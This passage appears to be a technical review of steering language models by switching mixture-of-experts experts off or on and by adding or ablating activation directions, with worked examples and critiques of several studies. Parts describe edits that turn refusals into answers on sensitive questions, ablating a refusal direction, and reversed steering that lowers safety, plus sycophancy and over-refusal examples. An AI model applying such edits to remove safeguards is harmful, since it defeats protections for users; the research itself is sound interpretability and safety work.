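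If four experts have probabilities 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and $k = 2$, the first two normally run, with weights 0.40/0.70 = 0.571 and 0.30/0.70 = 0.429. The table gives the weights after each edit.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.571 | 0.429 | – | – |
| Expert 1 off, gate-weight edit | 0 | 1.0 | – | – |
| Expert 1 off, router-score edit | – | 0.6 | 0.4 | – |
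| Expert 4 forced on, gate-weight edit | 0.5 | – | – | 0.5 |
| Expert 4 forced on, router-score edit (tiny $\epsilon$) | 0.5 | – | – | 0.5 |

The second expert supplies the whole routed output after the gate-weight edit, but after the router-score edit it shares the output with the third expert, with weights of 0.30/0.50 = 0.6 for the second and 0.20/0.50 = 0.4 for the third.

Both edits do more than delete the first expert's contribution, which alone would leave the layer's output at 0.429 times what the second expert computes. The gate-weight edit also increases the weights of the remaining experts. The second expert's weight more than doubles in this example, but in R1, where eight experts run at roughly equal weights, losing one would raise the others by only about 14%. The router-score edit keeps the number of running experts constant by running another in place of the first, so a change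 in behaviour might come from the missing expert or the new one. Choosing a replacement value in an ordinary ablation raises the same difficulty. A researcher who wants to attribute an effect to one expert therefore has some reason to prefer the gate-weight edit.

If the aim is to switch off the fourth expert, both edits do nothing for this token, because the router had not selected it.

### Forcing an expert on

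Dahlke and colleagues force an expert on with gate weights by adding it to the selected set whatever its score, dropping the lowest-weighted expert if they need to make room. They give the added expert the highest weight in the set, then rescale the weights. In the example, the fourth expert replaces the second and gets the same weight as the first, 0.40. Rescaling raises both weights to 0.5.

With router scores, Wang and colleagues place the forced expert just above the highest score:

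$$\tilde s_e = \max_j s_j + \epsilon.$$

The router now selects the fourth expert and the first. Their weights are

$$g_4 = \frac{e^{\epsilon}}{1 + e^{\epsilon}}, \qquad g_1 = \frac{1}{1+e^{\epsilon}}.$$

With a tiny margin, these are also 0.5 and 0.5. The two methods differ when switching an expert off but nearly agree when forcing one on.

The size of the margin matters here, but not when switching an expert off. With $\epsilon = 1$, the fourth expert's weight is 0.73, and with $\epsilon = 5$ it is 0.993, leaving almost nothing for the first. Te Lintelo and colleagues describe earlier methods as setting scores to plus or minus infinity, and suspect that the resulting extreme weights are why hard forcing worked less well than their own shifts. Their criticism applies fully to infinite scores but less to the finite version that Wang and colleagues use, where a small margin keeps the top two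 weights nearly equal.

### Why forcing is more intrusive

Switching an expert off affects only the tokens for which the router would have chosen it. R1's routers pick eight of 256 experts, so an average expert runs on about 3% of tokens. Experts that researchers select probably run more often than that, at least on the relevant text. Forcing an expert on changes the layer's output for almost every token. For nearly all tokens it adds an expert that the router did not choose, and for the rest it usually increases that expert's weight.

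Each forced expert also replaces one that the router had selected. In the example, the second expert loses its 43% share to the expert with the lowest probability in the layer. The forced expert has to process tokens unlike those it usually received in training, so there is little reason to expect a sensible output. Switching an expert off with the router-score edit also brings in an expert that the router had not selected, but this is the runner-up, which the router scored almost as highly as those it selected.

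This problem is worse in some models because they run few experts per token. Wang and colleagues force at most $k$ experts in a layer and, if there are more candidates, keep those with the highest scores. GPT-OSS-120B runs four routed experts per token, so if four are forced in one layer, they run on every token with equal weights and the router has no influence in that layer. Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5-MoE run only two, so a single forced expert makes up half of the experts that run on each token.

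Switching off experts can still damage the model. An expert that the router uses constantly may be very important, and suppressing many experts can do more damage than forcing one on. These methods also leave the shared experts unchanged. Dahlke and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's own tests found a large loss of ability when those were removed.

### How many experts, in which layers and on which tokens

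Dahlke and colleagues usually edited ten experts. Five to seven experts had stood out in their map of refusal scores, and they kept the number low to limit side effects. Wang and colleagues instead tried different experts and numbers of experts on their development sets. They switch off many more experts. For planning in Qwen3-30B-A3B, they switch off 200 of the 6,144 routed experts, or about four per layer.

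Switching off too many experts can stop the model from solving a problem. On one counting problem, the model still found the answer with 30 experts linked to execution switched off, though more slowly. With 100 switched off, it repeated a fragment of arithmetic until it ran out of tokens. A development set helps to find how many experts can be switched off before this happens. It also guards against choosing a list of experts that only suits the prompts used to build it. Dahlke and colleagues' reasoning-language experiment carries this risk because they selected the experts and measured the effect on the same 600 prompts.

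The effect of an edit can depend on which layers it changes. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, Chen and colleagues found many language-exclusive experts in the early and late layers and few in the middle. They interpret the early layers as understanding a particular language, the late layers as writing in it, and the middle layers as doing work shared across languages. Switching off exclusive experts in each group of layers supported this interpretation. Early edits mainly harmed understanding, late edits made the model mix languages, and middle edits had little effect. To improve the model's performance in a language like Swahili, they therefore steer only the middle layers, guiding the router towards experts it often uses for English or Chinese.

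Te Lintelo and colleagues apply their shift to the router only while the model processes the prompt, not while it generates the answer. The shift still affects the answer because attention heads continue to use the altered prompt positions. In early experiments, extending the shift to the generated tokens didn't raise the success rate, and it let through more unrelated harmful requests.

In Wang and colleagues' work, by contrast, the model re-checks during the writing, mostly after it has found its answer, and steering only that part gave the full saving in length. When they suppressed the planning experts only briefly, the model tended to resume its checks as soon as the suppression ended. A plausible explanation for the difference is that processing the question largely determines whether a model gives an opinion, but whether it checks again is determined many times as it writes.

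### Hard and soft edits

The edits in the worked example are hard: the listed expert is in or out, whatever the token. A soft edit adds a limited amount to an expert's score, and the router can still overrule it. Te Lintelo and colleagues use

$$z'_e = z_e + \alpha\,\sigma\,\hat S_e,$$

where $z_e$ is the router's original score, $\hat S$ is the table that remains after they remove its small entries, and $\alpha$ sets the strength.

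Adding 1.0 to the score of the fourth expert in the example multiplies its probability of 0.10 by $e^{1.0} \approx 2.7$ relative to the others. The result, 0.27, is still below the second expert's 0.30, so the edit has no effect. If we add 1.2, the fourth expert reaches 0.33 and displaces the second, with a weight of 0.45 against 0.55 for the first. An addition of 0.2 would be enough on a token where the fourth expert started at 0.25, but even 3.0 would be too little where it started at 0.01. A soft edit therefore brings the expert in mainly on tokens where the router already gave it a fairly high probability.

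This also explains why the strength needs careful tuning. A large enough shift carries the expert over the cut-off for nearly every token, which turns the soft edit into a hard one. When te Lintelo and colleagues steered Qwen3-30B-A3B towards political neutrality, they saw almost no effect up to $\alpha = 0.75$. At 1.25 the model took no position on 90.8% of political questions, and at 1.5 the share of harmless questions it declined also rose by 50 percentage points. The team chose the strength separately for each model and behaviour, taking the most successful setting whose measured side effects stayed within five points of the unsteered model.

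Chen and colleagues make the size of the shift depend on the token:

$$z'_e = z_e + \lambda\, W(e)\, |z_e|,$$

where $W(e)$ is the expert's share of use for the language they steer towards and $\lambda$ sets the strength. They intend experts that are more relevant to the current input to get a larger push. The absolute value only partly achieves this. An expert with a score of 4 gets a strong push, but so does one with a score of −4, which the router considers a poor match. The second expert will usually stay below the cut-off anyway, so the flaw may cost little in practice.

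## What changed when experts were switched off or forced on?

In the simplest test of these methods, Dahlke and colleagues switched off ten experts in DeepSeek-R1 and counted how many refusals turned into answers. They asked the model 756 versions of the question "What happened yesterday at Berlin Wall?", changing the time and place. The times covered every year from 1980 to 2025 and a few relative dates such as "last month", and the places included Heathrow, Manhattan, Singapore, Beijing and Shanghai.

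R1 responded in three ways. It refused some questions with a standard apology and answered others with general facts about the place, in both cases without reasoning first. Dahlke and colleagues call the general answers "aligned" because R1 seems to have learned them in the last stage of its training, but "stock answers" is clearer. R1 reasoned at length before answering the rest. It usually reasoned about questions on the 1980s and 1990s and usually gave stock answers to questions about recent events, but it refused many questions about places in China.

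| Experts switched off | Prompts | Refusals that became answers | Answers that became refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten selected | 756 template questions | About 40% | None |
| Ten random | 756 template questions | About 9% | About 1% |
| Ten selected | 1,360 sensitive questions | 52% | About 1.3% |

Switching off the selected experts had more than four times the effect of switching off random ones, so it matters which experts are off. But nearly a quarter of the effect might have come from switching off any ten experts.

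Switching off the random experts was probably a weaker intervention. The routers often used the selected experts on the questions that R1 refused, but they rarely use an average expert, so switching off an average expert changes very little. A stricter control would use random experts that run as often as the selected ones on the same prompts. The comparison also used only one random set, which limits the conclusions we can draw from it.

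Another concern is that the team measured the 40% on the same questions it used to choose the experts. The 1,360 sensitive questions address this well, because they don't follow the template and the ten experts mattered there too. However, the team reports no random control for these questions.

Dahlke and colleagues' conclusion that the experts correspond to "the general concept of answer refusal" goes further than their data. The second set of questions covered topics that are politically sensitive in China, and many of the refusals in the first set also concerned China. An expert that helps R1 recognise these topics would score highly and affect refusals in both sets, even if it had no effect on other refusals. One could separate the two explanations by testing the same ten experts on refusals about an unrelated subject, such as requests for a stranger's home address.

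Switching off the ten experts also changed how R1 responded to some questions it had not refused. When the team asked what happened at the Berlin Wall in 2023, the original model gave a stock answer about the Wall's history, while the edited model started to reason about the question.

### Forcing the same experts on

Forcing these experts on produced more refusals, as expected if they contribute to refusals, but the effect was smaller. About 10% of the stock answers became refusals, and about 3% of responses changed in the opposite direction. The number of answers that R1 reasoned about fell by 17%. Most of these became stock answers, and 3.6% became refusals.

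Dahlke and colleagues write in their abstract that forcing the experts on led to "significantly higher refusal rates". In the body of the paper, they call the effect "less pronounced" than the effect of suppressing them. Both descriptions can be true, since refusals did rise, but someone who read only the abstract could easily think forcing was the stronger intervention. The team reports no significance test for the increase and no control in which they forced random experts on.

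That control would have been useful because forcing experts on disturbs far more tokens than switching them off. But disturbance alone seems to make R1 refuse less. Switching off random experts turned 9% of refusals into answers but only 1% of answers into refusals. Forcing the selected experts on moved R1 toward refusing, which is some evidence that the effect is specific to those experts.

It's less clear that the effect is specific to refusal. When the experts were forced on, more of the reasoned answers became stock answers than became refusals. R1 gives both stock answers and refusals without reasoning first, so the ten experts may be involved in responding immediately as well as in refusing. The Berlin Wall question fits this reading, since its stock answer became a reasoned one, but it is a single example.

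### Did R1 get worse at anything else?

To check for general damage, the team ran R1 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions in eight categories. A language model grades the answers out of ten. The team reports scores for every category except science and technology.

| Category | Original R1 | Ten selected experts off |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 7.44 | 8.56 |
| Extraction | 8.88 | 8.95 |
| Humanities | 9.10 | 9.08 |
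| Mathematics | 9.45 | 9.35 |
| Reasoning | 8.17 | 8.48 |
| Roleplay | 8.95 | 9.22 |
| Writing | 9.07 | 9.13 |

The average over these categories rose from 8.72 to 8.97. About two thirds of the rise comes from coding, which has only ten questions, so a few failed answers could account for the difference. The improvement surprised Dahlke and colleagues, who think it is too early to draw strong conclusions.

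These scores rule out serious damage, such as R1 losing its ability to write or do arithmetic. They can't rule out a small loss, because the coding score rose by more than a point for no obvious reason, and a half-point loss elsewhere could just as easily go unnoticed. MT-Bench also doesn't test whether R1 became less accurate on the questions it had previously refused, and nobody had checked its answers to those questions before.

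### Changing the language

Refusal might be unusually easy to change, because developers tend to add it at the end of training. Dahlke and colleagues therefore tried to change the language R1 reasons in, which they believe training embedded more deeply. They switched off the ten experts most closely linked to English reasoning and repeated their 600 addition questions.

R1 switched to Chinese on 43 of the 400 prompts (10.75%) for which it had reasoned in English. In the control, with ten unrelated experts off, it did so on only one prompt (0.25%). The effect is much smaller than the effect on refusals, but the control is much cleaner.

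The printed example asks "What is 10 plus 5?" in Chinese and requests an answer in English, so R1 could plausibly have used either language. If most of the 43 prompts were like this, the edit may have changed the language only because R1 was already almost as likely to use the other one, and it would have had little effect on a question written entirely in English.

Chen and colleagues got much larger effects on language in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They switched off the experts that the router uses mainly for one language, in the early, middle or late layers. They then gave the model school mathematics problems in eight languages and measured its accuracy and its consistency, meaning how often it answered in the language of the question. The table gives the average change in percentage points.

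| Layers edited | Accuracy in that language | Accuracy in the other languages | Consistency in that language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | −11.4 | −1.2 | +1.1 |
| Middle | −0.9 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Late | −6.1 | −0.3 | −33.9 |

The effects varied widely between languages, which the averages don't show. The early-layer edit cut accuracy in Swahili from 54.8% to 6.8% but barely affected Spanish. Switching off French experts in the late layers cut consistency in French from 88.0% to 3.6%, while accuracy on the same problems rose slightly. The model could still solve the problems but rarely kept to French. The corresponding edit did not affect English.

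Comparing languages is a better control than using random experts. The router uses both the Swahili experts and the French experts heavily for some language, yet switching off each set mostly affected its own language. The comparison between layers is weaker because the middle layers contain few experts that belong to one language. The middle edit therefore switched off fewer experts than the others did, which may be part of the reason it had so little effect.

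The team then tried to improve the model's performance by raising the router's scores for middle-layer experts that it often uses for English. They tested the model on mathematics problems in six other languages, and average accuracy rose from 80.8% to 82.7%. Swahili improved most, from 52.8% to 60.0%, while Japanese and German didn't change. Steering towards experts used for Chinese raised the average by only 0.7 points and lowered accuracy in Bengali by 1.6 points.

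Every score in this test is a multiple of 0.8, as it would be with 125 problems per language, so a gain of 0.8 is one more correct answer. Steering towards English added 14 correct answers across the six languages, nine of them in Swahili. The improvement in Swahili looks real, but the others are too small to distinguish from chance. Applying the same steering to the early or late layers made performance worse, which supports steering the middle layers, at least in this one model.

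### Faithfulness and safety

Fayyaz and colleagues tested expert steering more widely, on six models and 11 benchmarks. They report that it raised faithfulness by up to 27 percentage points and safety by up to 20, though most of the gains were smaller.

To find experts linked to faithfulness, the researchers gave each model the same questions with and without a passage that contained the answer. They then steered towards the experts that the router used more when the passage was present. In one example, Qwen3 was given a passage with the claim that Google developed the iPod. When asked who developed it, the model normally answered "Apple", but it answered "Google" after steering.

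Five benchmarks measured faithfulness, and a sixth, MCTest, tested ordinary reading comprehension. The table gives Fayyaz and colleagues' scores for three of the models before and after steering.

| Benchmark | What a faithful model does | Qwen3-30B-A3B | GPT-OSS-120B | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithEval, inconsistent | Points out that the documents disagree | 28 → 45 | 74 → 88 | 40 → 45 |
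| FaithEval, unanswerable | Reports that the answer is missing | 47 → 59 | 37 → 43 | 26 → 38 |
| FaithEval, counterfactual | Follows a document with altered facts | 52 → 57 | 35 → 42 | 68 → 70 |
| CF-TriviaQA | Follows a document with altered facts | 81 → 85 | 52 → 64 | 82 → 82 |
| MQuAKE | Follows a sentence with an altered fact | 81 → 97 | 83 → 97 | 97 → 94 |
| MCTest (control) | Answers questions about a story | 95 → 95 | 95 → 98 | 84 → 83 |

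Qwen3 and GPT-OSS-120B each gained about 11 points on average across the five faithfulness benchmarks, and OLMoE gained about 3. The 27-point gain came from a model that is not in the table.

The gains on missing answers and contradictory documents are the most useful. They also show that steering did more than make the model copy from the text, since these cases have no single correct phrase to copy. On the other three faithfulness benchmarks, the model scores well by repeating false statements from the document. Following the document is useful if it is a company's current price list and the model's own knowledge is out of date, but not if the document is wrong.

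For safety, the team steered towards experts that the router used more on refusals than on harmful answers. They then measured the share of responses to harmful requests that a separate classifier, Llama-Guard-3-8B, labelled safe. The 20-point gain was for Qwen3 on one benchmark of adversarial prompts, where its score rose from 7% to 27%. Qwen3 already scored 98% or more on the other three safety benchmarks, so it could gain at most 2 points on each. GPT-OSS-120B scored 100% on all four before steering. Phi-3.5-MoE also had little room to improve, and its scores changed by between −1 and +4 points.

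Mixtral-8x7B is a better test of the method's effect because it had more room to improve. Its scores on the four benchmarks rose by 5, 3, 14 and 4 points, to between 17% and 86%. These gains are modest, and many of the model's responses were still unsafe.

Safety training often makes a model refuse harmless requests too. None of the models refused any of 100 harmless instructions with alarming verbs, such as "How to capture precious moments?", but the team detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, so they would have missed a vague or unhelpful answer. Fluency scores fell by at most one point out of 100 in Qwen3, GPT-OSS-120B, Phi-3.5-MoE and Mixtral.

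Steering in the opposite direction lowered safety. Fayyaz and colleagues take this as a sign that safety training doesn't reach every route through a model's experts.

The main results compare steered models only with unsteered ones, not with models that had random experts switched off or forced on. The stable scores on MCTest and fluency make general damage to the model an unlikely explanation for the changes, but they don't show that the chosen experts were necessary. Other experts might also have produced some of the smaller gains.

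### Shorter reasoning

Wang and colleagues ran random controls throughout. They tested four models on four benchmarks: MATH500 and AIME 2026 (competition mathematics), GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions) and AICrypto (cryptography). Steering shortened the output in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by between 18.6% and 63.3%, with a median of 30.4%. Each cell of the table gives the change in generated tokens, followed by the change in accuracy in percentage points.

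| | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | −32.2%, 0.0 | −23.1%, +0.6 | −62.4%, +0.4 | −33.3%, +1.1 |
| AIME 2026 | −24.9%, +2.2 | −22.0%, +2.1 | −18.6%, 0.0 | −30.9%, +3.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | −21.2%, −0.5 | −19.8%, −0.3 | −23.9%, +1.5 | −37.6%, +0.5 |
| AICrypto | −44.9%, +2.2 | −30.0%, +1.0 | −63.3%, +0.5 | −56.0%, +0.5 |

Accuracy fell in only two settings, both on GPQA-Diamond, and by no more than half a percentage point. The largest gains were on AIME, but AIME has only 30 problems a year, so a gain of 3.3 points is one more problem solved per attempt on average. Steering shortened the models' reasoning most on MATH500 and AICrypto, where they often find the answer early and then spend a long time confirming it.

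The random edits lengthened the output in 14 of the 16 settings and often lowered accuracy. General disturbance to the model therefore can't explain any of the shortening from the targeted edits in those 14 settings. This makes the result more convincing than the corresponding one for refusals in R1, where random edits had a weaker version of the same effect as the targeted ones, so general disturbance could explain part of it.

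The system instruction to reason concisely saved less than steering in every setting, with a median saving of about 15%, and it lowered Gemma-4's accuracy on AIME by 7.3 points.

The team chose the experts using development problems that were often quite different from the test problems. They chose the edits for GPQA-Diamond on a general knowledge benchmark and those for AICrypto on mathematics problems. For AIME they had only 15 development problems. The savings carried over to the test in each case, so the edits can't depend much on the subject.

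Forcing experts on was less useful. Wang and colleagues found that strengthening the experts linked to a behaviour didn't reliably improve accuracy. The researchers could get the models to put less effort into a problem but not to reason better.

### Why switching off planning experts worked

In every setting, the best edit switched off experts linked to planning, and sometimes it also changed experts linked to other behaviours. This is odd because planning seems essential to solving a problem. Reflection, in which the model doubts or checks its earlier work ("Wait, let me double-check"), would be the more obvious target.

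The team compared switching off different types of experts on 100 MATH500 problems with Qwen3-30B-A3B. Switching off 200 planning experts shortened the output by 22%. Switching off reflection experts lengthened it by 5%, and switching off restatement experts, which the router uses more when the model repeats earlier results, lengthened it by 1%. Switching off execution experts, which are linked to the derivation, lengthened the output by 52%, and a stronger version of this edit reduced accuracy to 40%.

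One of the problems shows what happened. It asks how many battalions of four upper-class and eight lower-class soldiers one can form from five upper-class and ten lower-class soldiers. The answer is

$$\binom{5}{4}\binom{10}{8} = 5 \times 45 = 225.$$

The unedited model found this quickly and then checked it four times. The table shows the number of rounds of checking and the number of sentences the judge labelled as reflection and planning.

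| Experts switched off | Tokens | Rounds of checking | Reflection sentences | Planning sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,494 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| 200 for planning | 1,076 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 100 for reflection | 1,579 | 4 | 3 | 15 |
| 100 for restatement | 1,866 | 5 | 7 | 15 |

With the reflection experts off, the model expressed fewer doubts but checked its answer just as often. Wang and colleagues explain that when the model checks an answer, it starts the new calculation with a small plan, such as "Let me check again" or "Alternatively, let me compute it directly", whether or not it has expressed a doubt first. If it expresses a doubt but makes no plan, it tends to settle the doubt in a sentence and move on.

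When the restatement experts were switched off, the model had trouble quoting its earlier results. It worked them out again, which gave it more to check.

The numbers aren't quite comparable, because the team switched off twice as many planning experts as reflection experts. Switching off more reflection experts might have had a larger effect. But both edits cut the model's expressions of doubt by more than half, and the reflection edit still saved nothing.

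If the explanation is right, switching off planning experts should make little difference until the model has an answer to check. To test this, the team ran Qwen3.6 on the first 100 MATH500 problems and steered it either only before or only after its first answer. That answer typically came just 8% of the way through the output.

Steering before the cut changed very little. The model reached its first answer after 422 tokens instead of 441, then continued for as long as it would have without steering. Steering only after the cut shortened the response as much as steering throughout. This is good evidence that steering works by reducing the checking and leaves the original solution mostly unchanged.

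Steering after the cut raised accuracy in this experiment from 84% to 97%. That is surprising, because steering improved the same model's accuracy on MATH500 by only 0.4 points in the main results. The token limits may explain the difference. The main experiment allowed up to 16,384 tokens for reasoning and another 4,096 for the answer, while the cut experiment allowed 16,384 in total. An unsteered model that kept checking might have run out of tokens before it gave a final answer. In that case, most of the 13-point gain would come from problems that the model had already solved without giving a final answer.

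To see what the model did instead of checking, the team found 314 places after the first answer where Qwen3.6 was about to begin a new stage of reasoning. They went back about 16 tokens from each place and had the model write about 170 tokens twice with the same random seed, once normally and once with the planning experts off. They used keywords to classify the first planning sentence in each continuation as wrapping up or trying a new angle.

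| Planning experts | Wraps up | Tries a new angle | Reasoning ends within about 170 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 23 | 23 | 5% |
| Off throughout | 68 | 11 | 17% |
| Off for a short stretch, then normal | 43 | 21 | 6% |

The model still wrote plans with its "planning experts" off, but those plans were more often to finish. In one case, the normal model suggested another approach to a problem it had already solved, while the steered model wrote that everything was consistent and gave its final answer. When the team switched the experts back on after a short stretch, the model was hardly more likely to stop than normal.

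The keywords placed only 46 of the 314 normal continuations and 79 of the steered ones in either category, so these counts describe a minority of the model's plans. The share of continuations in which reasoning ended more than tripled, and that measure doesn't depend on keywords.

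## How does adding a vector to the activations steer a model?

Adding a vector to the residual stream works in dense models too, unlike switching off experts. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) describes an early, simple way to make such a vector. The researchers ran a model on the words "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, and added the difference while the model continued the sentence "I hate you because". The model continued with an insult when the vector was absent, but with the vector it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

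### From one pair of prompts to hundreds

Turner and colleagues tested the idea more systematically on GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They made a vector by subtracting the activations on a blank prompt from those on "weddings", then checked whether the steered text contained a word such as "bride" or "honeymoon". About 2% of the model's texts did without the vector, and over 90% did when it was added at the best layer. This test is lenient, since one such word is enough. But the vector also improved the model's predictions of existing web text about weddings, while its predictions of other sentences stayed about as good as before.

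A vector from one pair of prompts also contains any unintended differences between them, such as how common their words are. Two other groups soon used many examples instead.

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, wanted more truthful answers. They trained a small classifier on the output of each attention head in LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, to tell true answers from false ones. They kept the 48 heads whose classifiers did best (the best one was right 83.3% of the time) and shifted the output of each towards its average on true answers. If $\theta_h$ is that direction for head $h$, and $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the head's output along it, the shift is $\alpha\sigma_h\theta_h$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. A fixed matrix $Q_h$ carries each head's output into the residual stream, so the shifts within a layer add up to one constant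 vector:

$$\alpha \sum_h \sigma_h\, Q_h\theta_h.$$

The method is therefore a form of activation addition that uses a vector built from selected heads. Shifting every head instead worked much less well.

Their test, TruthfulQA, has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The main score multiplies truthfulness by informativeness, since a model could otherwise do well by answering every question with "I have no comment". Steering raised this score from 32.5% to 65.1% in Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. In plain LLaMA-7B, with only 5% of the questions available for finding the directions, steering raised it from 30.5% to 43.5%. Putting solved examples in the prompt instead raised it to 49.5%, and combining the two methods raised it to 51.4%.

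Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, returned to the whole residual stream but averaged over hundreds of pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and the other with the letter of the opposite answer. Subtracting one prompt's activations from the other's cancels most of what the question contributes, and averaging the differences reduces what is peculiar to any one question.

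One of their behaviours was sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. They told Llama 2 7B that people should eat only dessert at every meal. The model called this a great idea when the sycophancy vector was added, and recommended a balanced diet when it was subtracted.

### Adding a direction and removing one

Suppose a researcher has recorded activations at one layer for two sets of text, one with a trait and one without. The difference-in-means vector is

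$$v = \bar{x}^{+} - \bar{x}^{-},$$

where $\bar{x}^{+}$ and $\bar{x}^{-}$ are the average activations on the two sets. Activation addition changes each activation $x$ to

$$x' = x + \alpha v.$$

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, use the same vector in a second way, which they call directional ablation. They divide $v$ by its length to get a unit vector $r$ and remove the part of the activation that lies along it:

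$$x' = x - (r \cdot x)\, r.$$

A small example shows how the two edits differ. In it, a model's activations have three entries and the trait is formality. The average activation is (4, 2, 4) on formal texts and (2, 1, 2) on informal ones. Then $v = (2, 1, 2)$, its length is 3, and $r = (2/3, 1/3, 2/3)$. The projection $r \cdot x$ measures how formal an activation is. It is 6 for the average formal text and 3 for the average informal one. The table shows the results of both edits on three new texts, with $\alpha = 1$.

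| Text | Original activation | After adding $v$ | After ablating $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal letter | (4, 4, 3), formality 6 | (6, 5, 5), formality 9 | (0, 2, −1), formality 0 |
| Message to a friend | (3, −1, 2), formality 3 | (5, 0, 4), formality 6 | (1, −2, 0), formality 0 |
| Line of computer code | (1, 2, −2), formality 0 | (3, 3, 0), formality 3 | (1, 2, −2), formality 0 |

Addition moves all three activations by the same vector, so formality rises by 3 whether or not the text was already formal. Ablation removes a lot of formality from the letter, less from the message and none from the code.

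Each edit therefore has a fault. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that addition makes the same change however much of the behaviour is already present, so the strength $\alpha$ alone doesn't determine how the steered model behaves. Subtracting $v$ to make the texts less formal would leave the letter at 3, like an ordinary informal text, but push the code to −3. Ablation has no adjustable strength and sets formality to 0, although informal texts average 3. As with zeroing a component, this value may rarely occur in the model's normal activations. A researcher who wants the letter to resemble an informal text could set its formality to 3 instead.

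Arditi and colleagues, who studied refusal, add their vector at a single layer but ablate the direction at every layer and token position, because later layers could otherwise write it back into the residual stream. When they added the refusal direction, a model from Google's Gemma family declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, a 2026 study, qualifies the "single direction" in their paper's title. It found several directions for different kinds of refusal, which share a large component.

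### Which layer, and which tokens?

Researchers usually choose the layer at which to add the vector by testing every layer. Panickssery and colleagues found that steering worked best at layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter version. In early layers, the activations grouped only by answer letter, A or B. About a third of the way through the model, they also began to group by whether the answer showed the target behaviour, and for refusal this happened abruptly at layer 10. A vector taken from an earlier layer would mostly encode the letter, while one added very late has few layers left to act on it.

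Some traits can be steered at early layers instead of middle ones. The wedding vector worked even at the first layer of GPT-2-XL and did best at layer 6 of 48. This makes sense because a topic such as weddings is closely tied to particular words, which the model has from the start.

Researchers also choose different token positions for the edit. Turner and colleagues added their vector near the start of the prompt, where attention heads at later positions could read it. Panickssery and colleagues added theirs at every position after the prompt, and Arditi and colleagues at every position, including those in the prompt. Editing more positions changes the activations more often, so a strength that works for one set of positions may be far too high or low for another.

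### How hard to push

The coefficient $\alpha$ means little by itself. It depends on whether $v$ has its original length or length one, and on how long the activations are. To see why, take a $v$ of length one at right angles to an activation of length 12. Adding $\alpha v$ turns the activation through an angle whose tangent is $\alpha/12$:

| $\alpha$ | Angle turned | Share of the original left after rescaling |
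|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14° | 97% |
| 12 | 45° | 71% |
| 120 | 84° | 10% |

The last column matters because models rescale the residual stream before each attention and feed-forward step. Rescaling keeps the input to those steps about the same size, so a longer vector takes up a larger share of it and leaves less for information about the text. With a very large $\alpha$, the next layer receives nearly the same input whatever the user wrote.

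A very small push changes almost nothing, a moderate one produces the behaviour, and a large one produces text that is irrelevant and eventually incoherent. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, measured this pattern in Llama 3.1 8B for 50 behaviours, including writing in capital letters, neuroticism and imitating Marie Curie. GPT-4.1 scored each answer for how strongly it showed the behaviour, how coherent it was and whether it addressed the question.

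The score for the behaviour rose to a peak at a low or moderate coefficient, then fell. Coherence and relevance dropped steadily as the coefficient grew and came close to zero at the largest values, so even the best setting for the behaviour reduced them somewhat. Averaged over all trials, relevance was 44 out of 100 with steering and about 80 with a prompt. The steering average appears to include the largest coefficients, in which case it overstates how much relevance is lost at a sensible setting.

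Li and colleagues saw a similar curve on TruthfulQA, but for a different reason. As they steered LLaMA-7B more strongly towards truth, it increasingly answered "I have no comment", which is truthful but uninformative, so its combined score for truthfulness and informativeness fell.

### Making a 70-billion-parameter model ask questions

Most of these experiments used small or old models. In August 2026, Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, applied the method to Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, after comparing how it and five other models respond to awkward requests. One of the requests was for a cheerful reply to a grieving friend. Claude Opus 4.7 asked a clarifying question instead of writing the text on 60 of 100 such prompts, and Llama did so on 42. None of the other four did so on more than five. (The study also uses "steered" for prompts that put pressure on a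 model, which is a different matter.)

Jalal-Kamali recorded Llama's activations at the last token of each prompt, before the model wrote anything. He averaged them separately for the prompts Llama responded to with a question and those it answered, took the difference between the two averages at layer 40 of 80, and scaled it to length one. The typical activation at that layer had a length of 12.1. He built the vector from 50 prompts and tested it on the other 50, adding it at every token position.

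| $\alpha$ | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts on which Llama asked back | 0% | 4% | 16% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 86% |

The behaviour became more common with each step from negative to positive strength, and the text stayed fluent even at ±12, where the added vector was about as long as the activation itself. The abstract's figure of "from 0% to 86%" compares the strongest negative and positive settings. Adding the vector roughly doubled the behaviour's rate from its normal 40%.

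He then ablated the direction at all 80 layers, and Llama responded with a question on nine test prompts instead of 21. When he repeated the experiment with the two halves of the data swapped, the number fell from 23 to five. The vectors from the two halves pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.82, although each came from only 50 prompts. As a control, he ablated a random direction of equal length, which hardly changed the count. He did not run this control for the other interventions.

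After the ablation, Llama still responded to a few prompts with a question. In the first test, the ablation also had the opposite of its intended effect on two of the 50 prompts, which Llama had answered normally before but now responded to with a question. Such reversals are much more common for other behaviours.

### When a vector has the opposite effect

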